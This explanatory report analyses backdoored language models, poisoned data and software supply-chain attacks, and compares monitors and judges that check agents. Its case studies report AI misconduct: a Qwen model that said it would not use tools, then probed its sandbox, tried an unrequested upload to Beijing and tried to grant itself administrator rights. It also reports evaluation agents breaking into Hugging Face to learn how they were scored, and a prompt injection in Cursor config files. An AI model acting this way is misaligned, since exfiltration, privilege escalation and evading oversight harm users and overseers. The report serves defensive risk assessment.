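The researchers had much more success checking each tool call before it ran. A small classifier first labels the call safe, warning or critical, which takes about four milliseconds. Only critical calls go to a second language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding a second model with 2 billion parameters kept the detection rate at 100% for this single payload, cut false alarms to 1.73%, and took about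 half a second per call on average. An even smaller second model let through two malicious uploads that the classifier had flagged.

If the repair agent's work resembled these conversations, its 500 calls a night would produce about nine false alarms, compared with 82 from the classifier alone. An engineer could deal with nine alarms the next morning, but some repairs would have stalled overnight.

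Boisvert and colleagues found that two run-time guardrails did little to stop their attacks. They also used three versions of GPT-5 to judge the agents' actions, with very uneven results.

| Judge | Web tasks: detection | Web tasks: false alarms | Retail and airline tasks: detection | Retail and airline tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
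| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

As a judge, GPT-5 mini was perfect on web tasks, but on customer service it flagged most of the legitimate actions and none of the malicious ones. An agent that shops on the web has little reason to send data to an outside service, but one that handles customer accounts does so constantly, so the judge has to work out whether each transfer is part of the task. Package downloads would make the repair agent hard to check for the same reason. The largest judge also wasn't the best, so a company would have to test a judge on its own agent's work before relying on it.

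In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed that agents check their own actions against their instructions. Their method, ReAgent, is designed for agents that write down a thought before each action. At every step, the agent's model checks whether the action matches the thought. After the task, the model reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone and compares it with the real one. If a backdoor produces an action without a matching thought, the first check should catch it. If it also produces a malicious thought, the reconstructed request should differ from the real one.

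Li and colleagues tested ReAgent with three models on file management, databases and online shopping. It let through between 2% and 48% of attacks and flagged between 3% and 24% of harmless runs, depending on the model and the task. With the more capable GPT-4o on file management, it let through 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless runs. The other defences they tried did clearly worse, often letting through more than 80% of attacks.

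ReAgent compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request only at the end, by which time the agent may have deleted files. It also struggles when the malicious action fits the request, such as when a shopping agent favours one brand. It would have similar trouble with a code repair that fixes the bug but adds a security flaw. ReAgent also relies on the backdoored model to judge its own behaviour, which works only if the attacker has left the model's judgement intact.

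### What an alarm is worth

A scanner's false alarms matter more when poisoned models are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 model in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A download site that scanned a million models would catch 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real.

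In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model is poisoned is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 91.4% of backdoored models and raised false alarms on 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates and with the same invented π, about one alarm in 1,060 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real with a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 10,500. To show with reasonable confidence that a scanner was that accurate, researchers would have to run it on more than 30,000 clean models without a single false alarm, and Zeng and colleagues used 31 clean models.

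The scanner can still help if the site runs a second test on the 10,094 flagged models. If that test had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the models that failed both would be poisoned. Two scanners that look for similar signs probably wouldn't be independent, so a different kind of test would help more. A single scan is also more informative where poisoned models are more common. If 1 in 100 models from unknown publishers were poisoned (again an invented figure), about half of those it flagged would be poisoned.

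The company with the repair agent can also reject a flagged model even if the alarm is almost certainly false, because it has only one model to check and probably several alternatives. If the download site rejected every flagged model, it would be accusing thousands of honest publishers.

### Removing a backdoor

False alarms would do less harm if backdoors could be removed, because a company could treat a suspicious model and keep using it. Li and colleagues tested two ways of removing them, and neither worked well. When they removed the 20% of a model's parameters closest to zero, the attacks still succeeded between 69% and 99% of the time. They also fine-tuned a backdoored database agent on 3,000 clean conversations. After three passes through the data, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time, which is consistent with the persistence that Boisvert and colleagues found.

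Experiments on models' internal activity suggest one reason why backdoors are hard to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while disabling certain others suppressed it. Removing the part of a model that recognises a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

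Targeted latent adversarial training is more promising. Researchers disturb the model's internal activity during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Matsuoka reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger. Zeng and colleagues note that an older defence, which prunes inactive neurons and then retrains the model, would target the neurons that Lazarus uses, but they haven't shown that it removes the payload.

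Microsoft's scanner doesn't try to remove backdoors, and AI News concludes that the main option once a model is flagged is to discard it. This is sensible for most companies, since replacing a downloaded model is easier than confirming that a repair has worked.

### The same checks for software

Security teams that install ordinary software don't rely on scanners alone. Four other checks are common, and they carry over to models unequally.

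| Check | What it can establish for software | Closest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | What the code is written to do | Reading the training data, if the publisher releases it |
| Signature | Who signed the file, and whether it has changed since | The same |
| Component inventory | Which components a product contains | A list of the base model, datasets and fine-tuning steps, as the publisher describes them |
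| Reproducible build | Whether the published program matches its source code | Repeating the training and obtaining the same weights |

Source review is the biggest loss in moving from conventional software to language models. A person can read poisoned training examples, but the guardrail tests suggest that many would look innocent, and reading an example doesn't show how it will affect the finished model.

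Reproducible builds don't transfer well to language models either. In software, several people compile the same source code independently, and if they all get identical files, nobody has tampered with the compilation. Training a large model again is expensive, and small differences in how parallel hardware orders its arithmetic can change the result. Even a perfect repetition would reproduce any backdoor that came from the data. The method is better suited to checking compressed models, since a company can often compress the original model itself and compare the result with the copy being distributed.

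Signatures work equally well for models and software. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody edits even a single neuron afterwards, the check fails. But a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor added before signing. The publisher may be hostile, may have trained on poisoned data without knowing it, or may have signed a file that an intruder had already altered. Zeng and colleagues write that provenance establishes who signed something and whether it has changed, "not whether it is safe". They recommend signed records that also list a model's ancestors and later fine-tuning, and further checks after delivery in case someone changes the stored file.

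Software has the same weakness. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code during the software build, so the source code looked clean and SolarWinds itself signed the infected update. A later software worm also carried valid provenance.

Code inspection can also fail when the code is public. In the xz compromise, the attacker hid the main payload in files that looked like test data, and put the instructions that activated it in the release package but not in the public repository, so reviewers who read only the repository would not have seen the whole attack. An engineer discovered the attack after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Even when reviewers can see all the malicious code, they may mistake a deliberate flaw for an accident.

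For the company with the repair agent, the laboratory's signature would cover only the original model. The fine-tuned version has different weights, so it needs a signature from the person who fine-tuned it. With both signatures, the company could rule out tampering on the download site and compare the fine-tuned model with a trustworthy original, but it would still have to trust whoever did the fine-tuning.

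## Whether a backdoored model has been found in real use

When Microsoft published its Lazarus research in November 2026, it said it had not seen attackers use the technique, as The Hacker News and Pogorelec both report. The statement covers only Lazarus, which is one way of editing a model's neurons, and not backdoors that come from poisoned training data. Microsoft also made the statement in the same week that it first described the method, so an attacker would have had to invent it independently to have used it by then.

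To confirm an attack, investigators would have to show that a model in use behaves harmfully under some condition, that the cause is in its weights, and that somebody put it there on purpose. The best-known suspicious cases do not meet this standard, mostly because nobody can show that the cause was deliberate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that "benign failures" as well as malicious changes can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

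### The Qwen upload attempt

The upload attempt that Cohere reported in October 2026 happened while the company was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents do the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting malware that arrives in a temporary folder and then runs. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model next tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked, but the sandbox had blocked it. The model's reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, KIberblick reports.

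Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere calculates that a service handling ten million agent turns a week could still produce up to 100 such calls in that time. At the same rate, the repair agent, which makes 500 calls a night, would attempt an upload at most about once every 200 nights.

The normal result on the second run is evidence against a backdoor triggered by the prompt. The trigger would have been present both times, and a backdoor that works 95% of the time would have had only a 5% chance of staying inactive on the second run. But the trigger could have been something that arose during the first run, such as the imaginary conversation. Backdoors can also misfire without a trigger, as those built by Pallakonda and colleagues occasionally did, and a rare misfire looks much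 like unwanted behavior that a model learned by accident.

Cohere does not claim that the attempt was deliberate, and Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers think it was more likely left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in sandboxes on its own cloud, where many tasks normally involved saving files to cloud storage, the model might occasionally repeat that step when a task doesn't call for it. The uploaded test string fits this explanation because it would be worthless to a spy, although an intruder might use one to check whether data can be sent out. VentureBeat later found nothing at the storage address, but the address may have existed at the time of the test.

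Cohere also sells models that compete with Qwen. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that, within hours, critics on X said the company had a conflict of interest. Cohere sells to governments, and in its post about the incident it asks governments to set rules on where models come from. It also notes there that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, in the year before March 2026. Cohere therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the incident, which is a reason to want outside confirmation but not to assume the log is false.

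Cohere published only one record of the incident, and it ends before the result of the upload. According to KIberblick, nobody has measured how other open-weight models behave in the same environment, so it isn't clear that Qwen is unusual. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by the day after Cohere's announcement.

In a separate offline test, the same model tried to create a temporary disk without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model tried to give itself those rights in a private part of the system. This suggests that the model generally tends to work around restrictions, which would be a safety problem even if nobody had planted a backdoor.

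### What the replays measured

To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own record and an unfinished command, and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model used the internal address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, though the sandbox had no working credentials to return.

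Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. Constantin reports that the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. These increases support the critics' case at least as much as Cohere's, because they show how strongly the result depends on what the researchers typed on the model's behalf. The destinations also included hosts belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Cohere responds that the original upload attempt happened without any such prompting.

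The security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times in an experiment described in its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Each replay started after the model had written the upload command and the test string but before it had written the destination. According to Wes, the model produced 52 distinct destinations, some of them invalid or apparently local.

The 64 replays had 52 distinct destinations, so no destination can have appeared more than 13 times. An attacker stealing data would normally need it to arrive at a particular place. Check Point's result therefore makes it less likely that the model had learned to send data to one address in this situation.

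It cannot show how often the model starts an upload that nobody requested. The chance of an upload to a destination d is

P(upload to d) = P(upload starts) × P(d, given that an upload has started).

In every replay the upload had already started, so Check Point measured only the last term. Even if all 64 replays had named the same server in Beijing, that would not show whether the model starts such an upload once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion. Cohere's completions have a similar limitation because they also begin inside a command, so the figure of 23% to 36% is not the rate at which the model seeks credentials during ordinary work.

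Check Point acknowledges this limit. When it also tried an earlier starting point, swapping the order of two download programs in a check for available tools changed how often the model then wrote a network command. A rate that depends on such a small detail is hard to apply to other tasks.

To measure how often uploads start, researchers would have to run the whole task from the beginning many times. If the rate were one in 100,000 calls, they would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Starting in the middle of a command takes much less computation, which may be why both companies did it.

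### Code that gets worse when certain words appear

The Qwen investigators never found a condition that reliably produced the upload. When researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike began testing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, they already suspected that politically sensitive words might affect the code it wrote (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

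The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of its standing instructions. One version was plain, and each of the others named a setting unrelated to the task, such as a company "based in Taiwan" or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model then scored the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

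CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when nothing was added to the instructions, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. An AI-generated summary of CrowdStrike's research in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), dated two months earlier, describes a much larger effect, with nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups.

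Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure is imprecise by itself. The evidence is stronger that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Errors by the automatic scorer would usually make such a difference look smaller, unless the political words also affected its scores.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. The model built a working application with a sign-up form and an administration panel, but the application never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. Severe flaws appeared every time they repeated the request. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

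This resembles a backdoor in that the effect depends on particular words in the input and comes from the weights, since the researchers ran the raw model without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. But the effect is far weaker than in the attack experiments, where a trigger often works more than 95% of the time. Even with the Tibet instructions, nearly three-quarters of the answers had no vulnerable code.

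CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It offers another explanation as plausible, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training in one narrow area causes bad behaviour in others.

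The detailed results concern DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its answers, although the finding is sometimes described as applying to Chinese models in general. The smaller model often showed even stronger biases, even though it began as a version of Llama, made by the American company Meta. The bias therefore seems to have passed from DeepSeek-R1 to the smaller model through training examples, which could happen without anyone intending it.

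An attacker who wanted deniability might prefer an effect this weak. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a company would need to examine about 400 answers to prompts with the suspect words and 400 to prompts without them. It would also have to guess the words, which CrowdStrike's researchers could do because the Chinese government's political sensitivities are well known. A deliberate attacker could choose something much harder to guess.

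### Malicious files and the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators have found a lot of hostile code in model files. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them gave a stranger control of any machine that loaded it, though JFrog said researchers might have uploaded it as a test. JFrog called this a "silent backdoor", which is correct in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, but it was ordinary malware and not a backdoor in the model's weights.

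These discoveries do show that people upload malicious models to public sites. But malware scanners detect malicious code, not backdoors in weights, so investigators would find many more files containing malicious code than backdoored weights even if the two were equally common.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The break-in could have affected far more people than any single upload, but Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

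Such a statement can be stronger evidence than a scan for backdoors, because a site that kept fingerprints of its files can detect any later change. The strength of that evidence depends on how many files the company checked and whether the intruders could have altered the fingerprints too. The statement covers only tampering during the break-in, not backdoors that publishers had already planted.

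### What the absence of confirmed cases shows

Suppose k backdoored models are in use, and each independently has a chance d that somebody will expose it and prove what it is. The chance that there would be no confirmed cases is

(1 − d)^k.

The values of d below are invented.

| Backdoored models in use | No confirmed case if d = 3% | No confirmed case if d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 70% |
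| 10 | 74% | 3% |
| 100 | 5% | Almost 0% |

The absence of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that there aren't hundreds of backdoored models in use, even if investigators are bad at finding them. It is weak evidence that there isn't a handful, which may be all a state needs to attack a few chosen companies.

d may well be low, because someone has to record the agent's actions when the backdoor fires, notice that one of them is wrong, trace the error to the weights, establish that it was deliberate and publish the result. If each of these five steps succeeded half the time, d would be about 3%.

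The Qwen case gives some idea of how much people miss. The model had been public for nine weeks when Cohere published its findings. KIberblick points out that the attempt came to light only because Cohere could see the calls its sandbox had blocked. If the model behaves similarly elsewhere, it could have made up to 900 such attempts in those nine weeks on a single service with ten million agent turns a week. Plain uploads to a foreign server like these ought to be among the easiest harmful actions to notice.

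In the Qwen and DeepSeek cases, researchers had the weights and published detailed evidence of strange behaviour, but they could not establish whether anyone had intended it. Some real backdoors might also be classed as unexplained quirks, and a count of confirmed attacks would leave them out.

None of this is evidence that backdoored models are in use. The low detection rate is also compatible with there being none, and treating every failure to find one as a sign of the attacker's skill makes the claim that they are in use impossible to test. Because the detection rate is low, estimates of the risk have to rest mainly on other things, such as who could plant a backdoor and what they would gain.

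The absence of known cases is evidence against a date trigger having already fired in a popular model, because many companies would have seen strange connections on the same night. It is very weak evidence against a backdoor that sometimes writes a security flaw into the repair agent's fixes.

A backdoor would also be much easier to prove in a tampered copy than in a model that was backdoored from the start, because investigators could compare the copy with the original. When the publisher plants the backdoor during training, there is no clean version to compare, and the publisher can blame the data. The first confirmed case will therefore probably be a tampered copy, whichever kind is more common.

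## How the risk compares with attacks on software packages and data

Attacks on software packages have a public record, which backdoored models lack. A package is ready-made code that other programs use. Developers get most packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers have compromised packages many times, and investigators have analyzed the malicious versions and published their findings.

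### SolarWinds and xz

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, about 18,000 organisations installed an infected update to Orion, a network-management program. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers then exploited only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or 0.6% of those that had installed the update. The infected updates went out from March, and the attack became public only in December, after the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

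The xz attack of 2024 took longer to prepare and did much less damage. xz is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began making useful contributions in late 2021, and after about a year the maintainer shared control of the project with Tan. In early 2024 Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. An engineer discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases, when it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

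Compromised software already had many of the traits that make a backdoored model worrying. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant on most of the machines it reached, and the xz backdoor did nothing unless someone presented the right key. Both attacks came from a supplier that the victims had good reason to trust.

### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud, which became public on 15 September 2025, required much less patience from the attacker. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces it to a single compromised npm package, a small library for handling colours. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for access tokens, which are passwords that programs use. If a token allowed the developer to publish packages, the malware published infected versions of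 those packages.

This let the worm spread quickly. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 500 affected packages, including some published by the security company CrowdStrike. According to BeyondMachines, a second wave in November 2025 reached more packages, including some from Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

The worm mainly stole credentials. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services among the targets. The worm also posted what it stole in public repositories, where other criminals could find it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the money lost, which would be hard to calculate because a thief may use a stolen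 key months later for a crime that looks unrelated.

### Miasma and the 73 Microsoft repositories

In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP released a version of the worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, for anyone to use. One variant, Miasma, appeared on 1 June in 32 npm packages that Red Hat publishes for its cloud services. Microsoft (2026) found more than 90 infected versions and traced them to the project's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its code. The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package, stole credentials from developers' machines and build servers, and tried to spread through other packages its victims controlled.

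CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week, and that the credentials the attackers used had been in logs of stolen data for nearly seven weeks. According to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026), another 57 packages were compromised on 3 June, and Red Hat said the attack had not affected its official products.

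Microsoft's analysis confirms reports that the infected packages carried valid provenance. An npm provenance record shows which pipeline built a package and from which repository. The attackers published through Red Hat's real pipeline, so the records on the first infected packages were authentic. When the worm later republished packages from other stolen accounts, it created false records through a public signing service. Better checking might expose the false records, but it would not reveal the hijacked pipeline, because an honest publisher would have supplied the same records.

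The connection with Microsoft's own repositories began before the Red Hat attack, on 19 May, when attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for managing long-running jobs, to PyPI. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that on 5 June somebody used the same contributor's account to add five files that left the package's own code unchanged to its GitHub repository. One contained malware, and the others were configuration files for the programming tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Downloading the repository was safe, but opening it in any of these tools would run the malware.

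Only the file for Cursor depended on a language model's judgement. It contained a prompt injection that presented the malware to the agent as a normal part of setting up the project. The files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI configured the harness to run the malware at the start of a session, before the model had any input. The file for VS Code needed no AI. A clean model that resisted every injection would therefore have protected its user in at most one of the four cases. The company with the repair agent faces the same problem, since its agent opens the repository every night and the harness may act on the settings it contains.

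Hours after the change, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, with 105 seconds between the first shutdown and the last. Kurmi identifies one malicious change, in one repository, but headlines such as The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* treat all 73 as infected. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* calls the link between the worm and the mass shutdown circumstantial, and notes that the disabled repositories were spread across four organisations, apparently by ownership.

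According to TechCrunch's *Microsoft's open source tools were hacked to steal passwords of AI developers*, Microsoft told reporters that it had removed repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and had notified "a small number of customers", but did not say how many. Microsoft later said it had reviewed and restored the repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). The best-documented damage came from the shutdown itself, which broke other companies' pipelines because one of the disabled repositories held a component they load each time they publish software to Microsoft's cloud.

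The attacks continued in August, when a related worm, ChainDrop, started from one npm maintainer's account. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives the total as more than 430 packages, and the infected versions again carried valid provenance. The install figure overstates the number of victims. Two billion installs a month is about 2.8 million an hour, but an attack would reach that many only if every package were infected at once and every installation took the newest version. Many of those installations are also the same build servers fetching the same package repeatedly.

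### Agents that install packages themselves

Attackers have started to target the software that agents are built from. In October 2026 they stole GitHub access tokens and then published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). On 29 October a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace for the code editor Cursor. An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's own channels were clean (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026).

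Attackers can also compromise agents through skills, the saved instructions that an agent can reuse. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code that steals credentials, so an engineer who checked such a skill on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

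In all these cases a person could have made the same mistake. Autonomy adds risk when the agent itself decides what to install. In the experiment that Schneier described, researchers registered package names that nobody had claimed, and coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, installed the packages. About 1.9% of the domains scanned had an instruction file that mentioned an unregistered package name.

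Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told Schneier's source that agents treat a supplier's documentation as "ground truth" and that their supervisors don't question it either. Unlike a prompt injection, the instruction may have been written in good faith. It becomes dangerous when a stranger registers the unclaimed name it mentions. A filter for hostile text would find only a normal installation command from a reputable company.

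Agents can also install packages more often than people do, which matters because many malicious versions are online for only a few hours. Suppose a bad version is available for w hours and a user installs the newest version every T hours. If the attack starts at a random moment, the chance of installing the bad version is

w / T, when w is less than T,

and it is certain otherwise. With w at 11 hours, as in the Cursor case, a developer who updates once a month has a 1.5% chance. An agent that updates every night has a 46% chance, and one that builds a fresh workspace every two hours is certain to get it. The calculation doesn't apply to a project that fixes the exact version of every package, although an agent with the job of updating old packages will change those versions itself.

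Agents could also reduce the risk. An agent can look up a package's age, publisher and history before every installation, which few developers do. No published study seems to have given people and agents the same tasks and counted the bad packages each installed. Hertz's team recorded that agents made some installations, but it had no human comparison group. So the claim that autonomy makes package attacks worse is still partly an inference, as is the similar claim about backdoored models.

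If the claim is right, autonomy alone doesn't move backdoored models up a company's list of priorities, because the repair agent's permissions make both a bad package and a bad model more harmful. The ranking depends on which of the two the company is more likely to install.

### Poisoned data

An attack on training data also reaches its victims through a component they trust, in this case text or images collected from the web. The best-known study of what such attacks cost is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2023. It describes two attacks that exploit the delay between someone checking a web page and a developer downloading it.

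The first is split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put anything at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of about 400 million, for $60.

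The other attack, frontrunning, targets collections that take a snapshot of a site at predictable times. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but if an attacker makes an edit just before the snapshot, the snapshot keeps it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else stopped them. But English Wikipedia had about 6.6 million articles at the time, so that would take about 430,000 malicious edits, and the site's administrators would surely notice long before the attacker finished.

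There are fairly simple defences. A dataset can list a fingerprint of each image so that developers can reject files that have changed, although this also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Several maintainers added fingerprints after hearing about the research. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in a random order or leave out very recent edits.

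Carlini and colleagues measured how much data an attacker could control, not what a model would learn from it. Most later studies have measured the effect of poisoned data on a model without testing whether an attacker could plant it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four behaviours they planted survived the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues also began with the poison already in the training data.

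These results can't be combined into a reliable estimate of what a backdoored agent would cost. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their text, ten times the share that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60, which suggests about $600. But ten times the share would cost more than ten times as much, because a sensible attacker buys the cheapest domains first. The $60 price was also for images in a public list, whereas a laboratory that trains a language model collects, filters and deduplicates its own text. Nobody has published an experiment that carries an attack from the open web to a working backdoor in a commercial model, and it would be hard to do one ethically.

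### The comparison

The table compares typical attacks of each kind. "Observed" refers to real attacks, and "experiment" to laboratory work.

| | Package attack | Data poisoning | Backdoored model | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | One publisher's account or token | A web page or an expired domain, for web data | A publishing account, or write access to a stored model | Observed for packages, experiment for the others |
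| Cost | Free tools, though some attacks take years | $60 for 0.01% of one image dataset, unknown for an agent | Under $30 to alter some models, unknown for getting one adopted | Planting measured, delivery not |
| Reach | Hundreds of packages within days | Any model trained on the data | Anyone who runs the model or its descendants | Observed for packages, inferred for the others |
| Delay before payoff | Seconds to months | Usually months | Until installation and then the trigger | Observed for packages, inferred for the others |
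| Precision of targeting | High if the attacker can choose victims after installation | Low | Fixed in advance by the trigger | Observed for packages, experiment for models |
| Visibility | Hours to years | Low, even to someone reading the data | Low | Observed for packages, experiment for the others |
| Recovery | New version, new credentials | Clean the data and retrain | Replace the model and check everything made from it | Observed for packages, largely inferred for models |

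Poisoning web data takes the least access because the attacker never has to break into anything. Package attackers usually steal an account, which has become easier than it sounds. The Red Hat credentials, for example, were in circulation for weeks before anyone used them. An attacker can publish a backdoored model without stealing anything, but taking over a popular model would require about the same access as taking over a popular package.

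The figures in the cost row are the most misleading, because researchers have measured the cost of planting a backdoor but not the cost of getting a company to install the model. For packages, the worms have nearly removed that second cost, since each victim who publishes packages gives the attacker new users who already trust that victim. No equivalent exists for models. A stolen token for a model-sharing site could in principle let an attacker alter every model its owner had published, but a worm would also have to make a working backdoor for each one.

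Download counts are a poor way to compare how many victims attacks on packages and models could reach. A build server may install a package thousands of times a month, while a company may download a model once and use it for every agent it runs. So two billion installs of npm packages and three million downloads of a Qwen model don't mean that packages reach 700 times as many victims. Investigators have seen one stolen account lead to hundreds of infected packages within days. For attacks on models and data, researchers have to infer the reach from how widely people use those models and data.

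How long an attack takes to work depends more on the attacker than on the method. Miasma began stealing as soon as someone installed it, but the xz attack took more than two years and failed. Someone who poisons web data usually has to wait for a laboratory to collect the data, train a model and release it. The publisher of a backdoored model can avoid most of that wait but still needs people to install the model.

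Software attacks can also be targeted precisely, though people often present this as an advantage of backdoored models because a trigger can be as narrow as the attacker likes. In the SolarWinds attack, the malware reported back from each infected network, and the attackers then chose the few victims they wanted. A trigger in a model's weights usually forces the attacker to choose in advance, without knowing who will install the model. A payload that downloads further instructions, as in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, would let the attacker choose later, but it would need an outside connection that a company could block. A backdoored model has a narrower advantage, which is that it can recognise a situation from its meaning, such as a request about a particular kind of company. Malicious code would need an explicit test that an analyst could read.

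Backdoored models differ from malicious packages most in how hard they are to detect, but packages are also harder to detect than the recent worms suggest. PyPI removed the malicious durabletask versions within hours. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that published eight malicious packages from August 2023 onward and was discovered only in 2026. These detection times are biased towards attacks that are easy to find, because they leave out attacks that nobody has found yet. Even so, someone who suspects a package can read its code to find out whether it is malicious, whereas existing tests can't show that a suspicious model is safe.

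### Why a bad model is harder to replace

A malicious package is separate from the programs that use it, and there is usually an earlier version without the malware. The registry removes the bad version, the maintainer publishes a good one, and users switch to it by changing a version number. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that a new version replaced the tampered extension. The new version could do the same job without the malicious code.

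Replacing the package doesn't undo what it has already done. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, argues that a company should treat any machine that installed the package as breached, because the malware may have sent the credentials away before the installation finished. The durabletask package was clean again within hours in May, but 17 days later somebody used the same contributor's account to attack its repository. Expert Insights reports that the security firm Cloudsmith suggested Microsoft had probably never fully replaced the credentials from the first breach. Miasma also made replacing credentials dangerous, because it could delete a victim's files if they cancelled a particular token.

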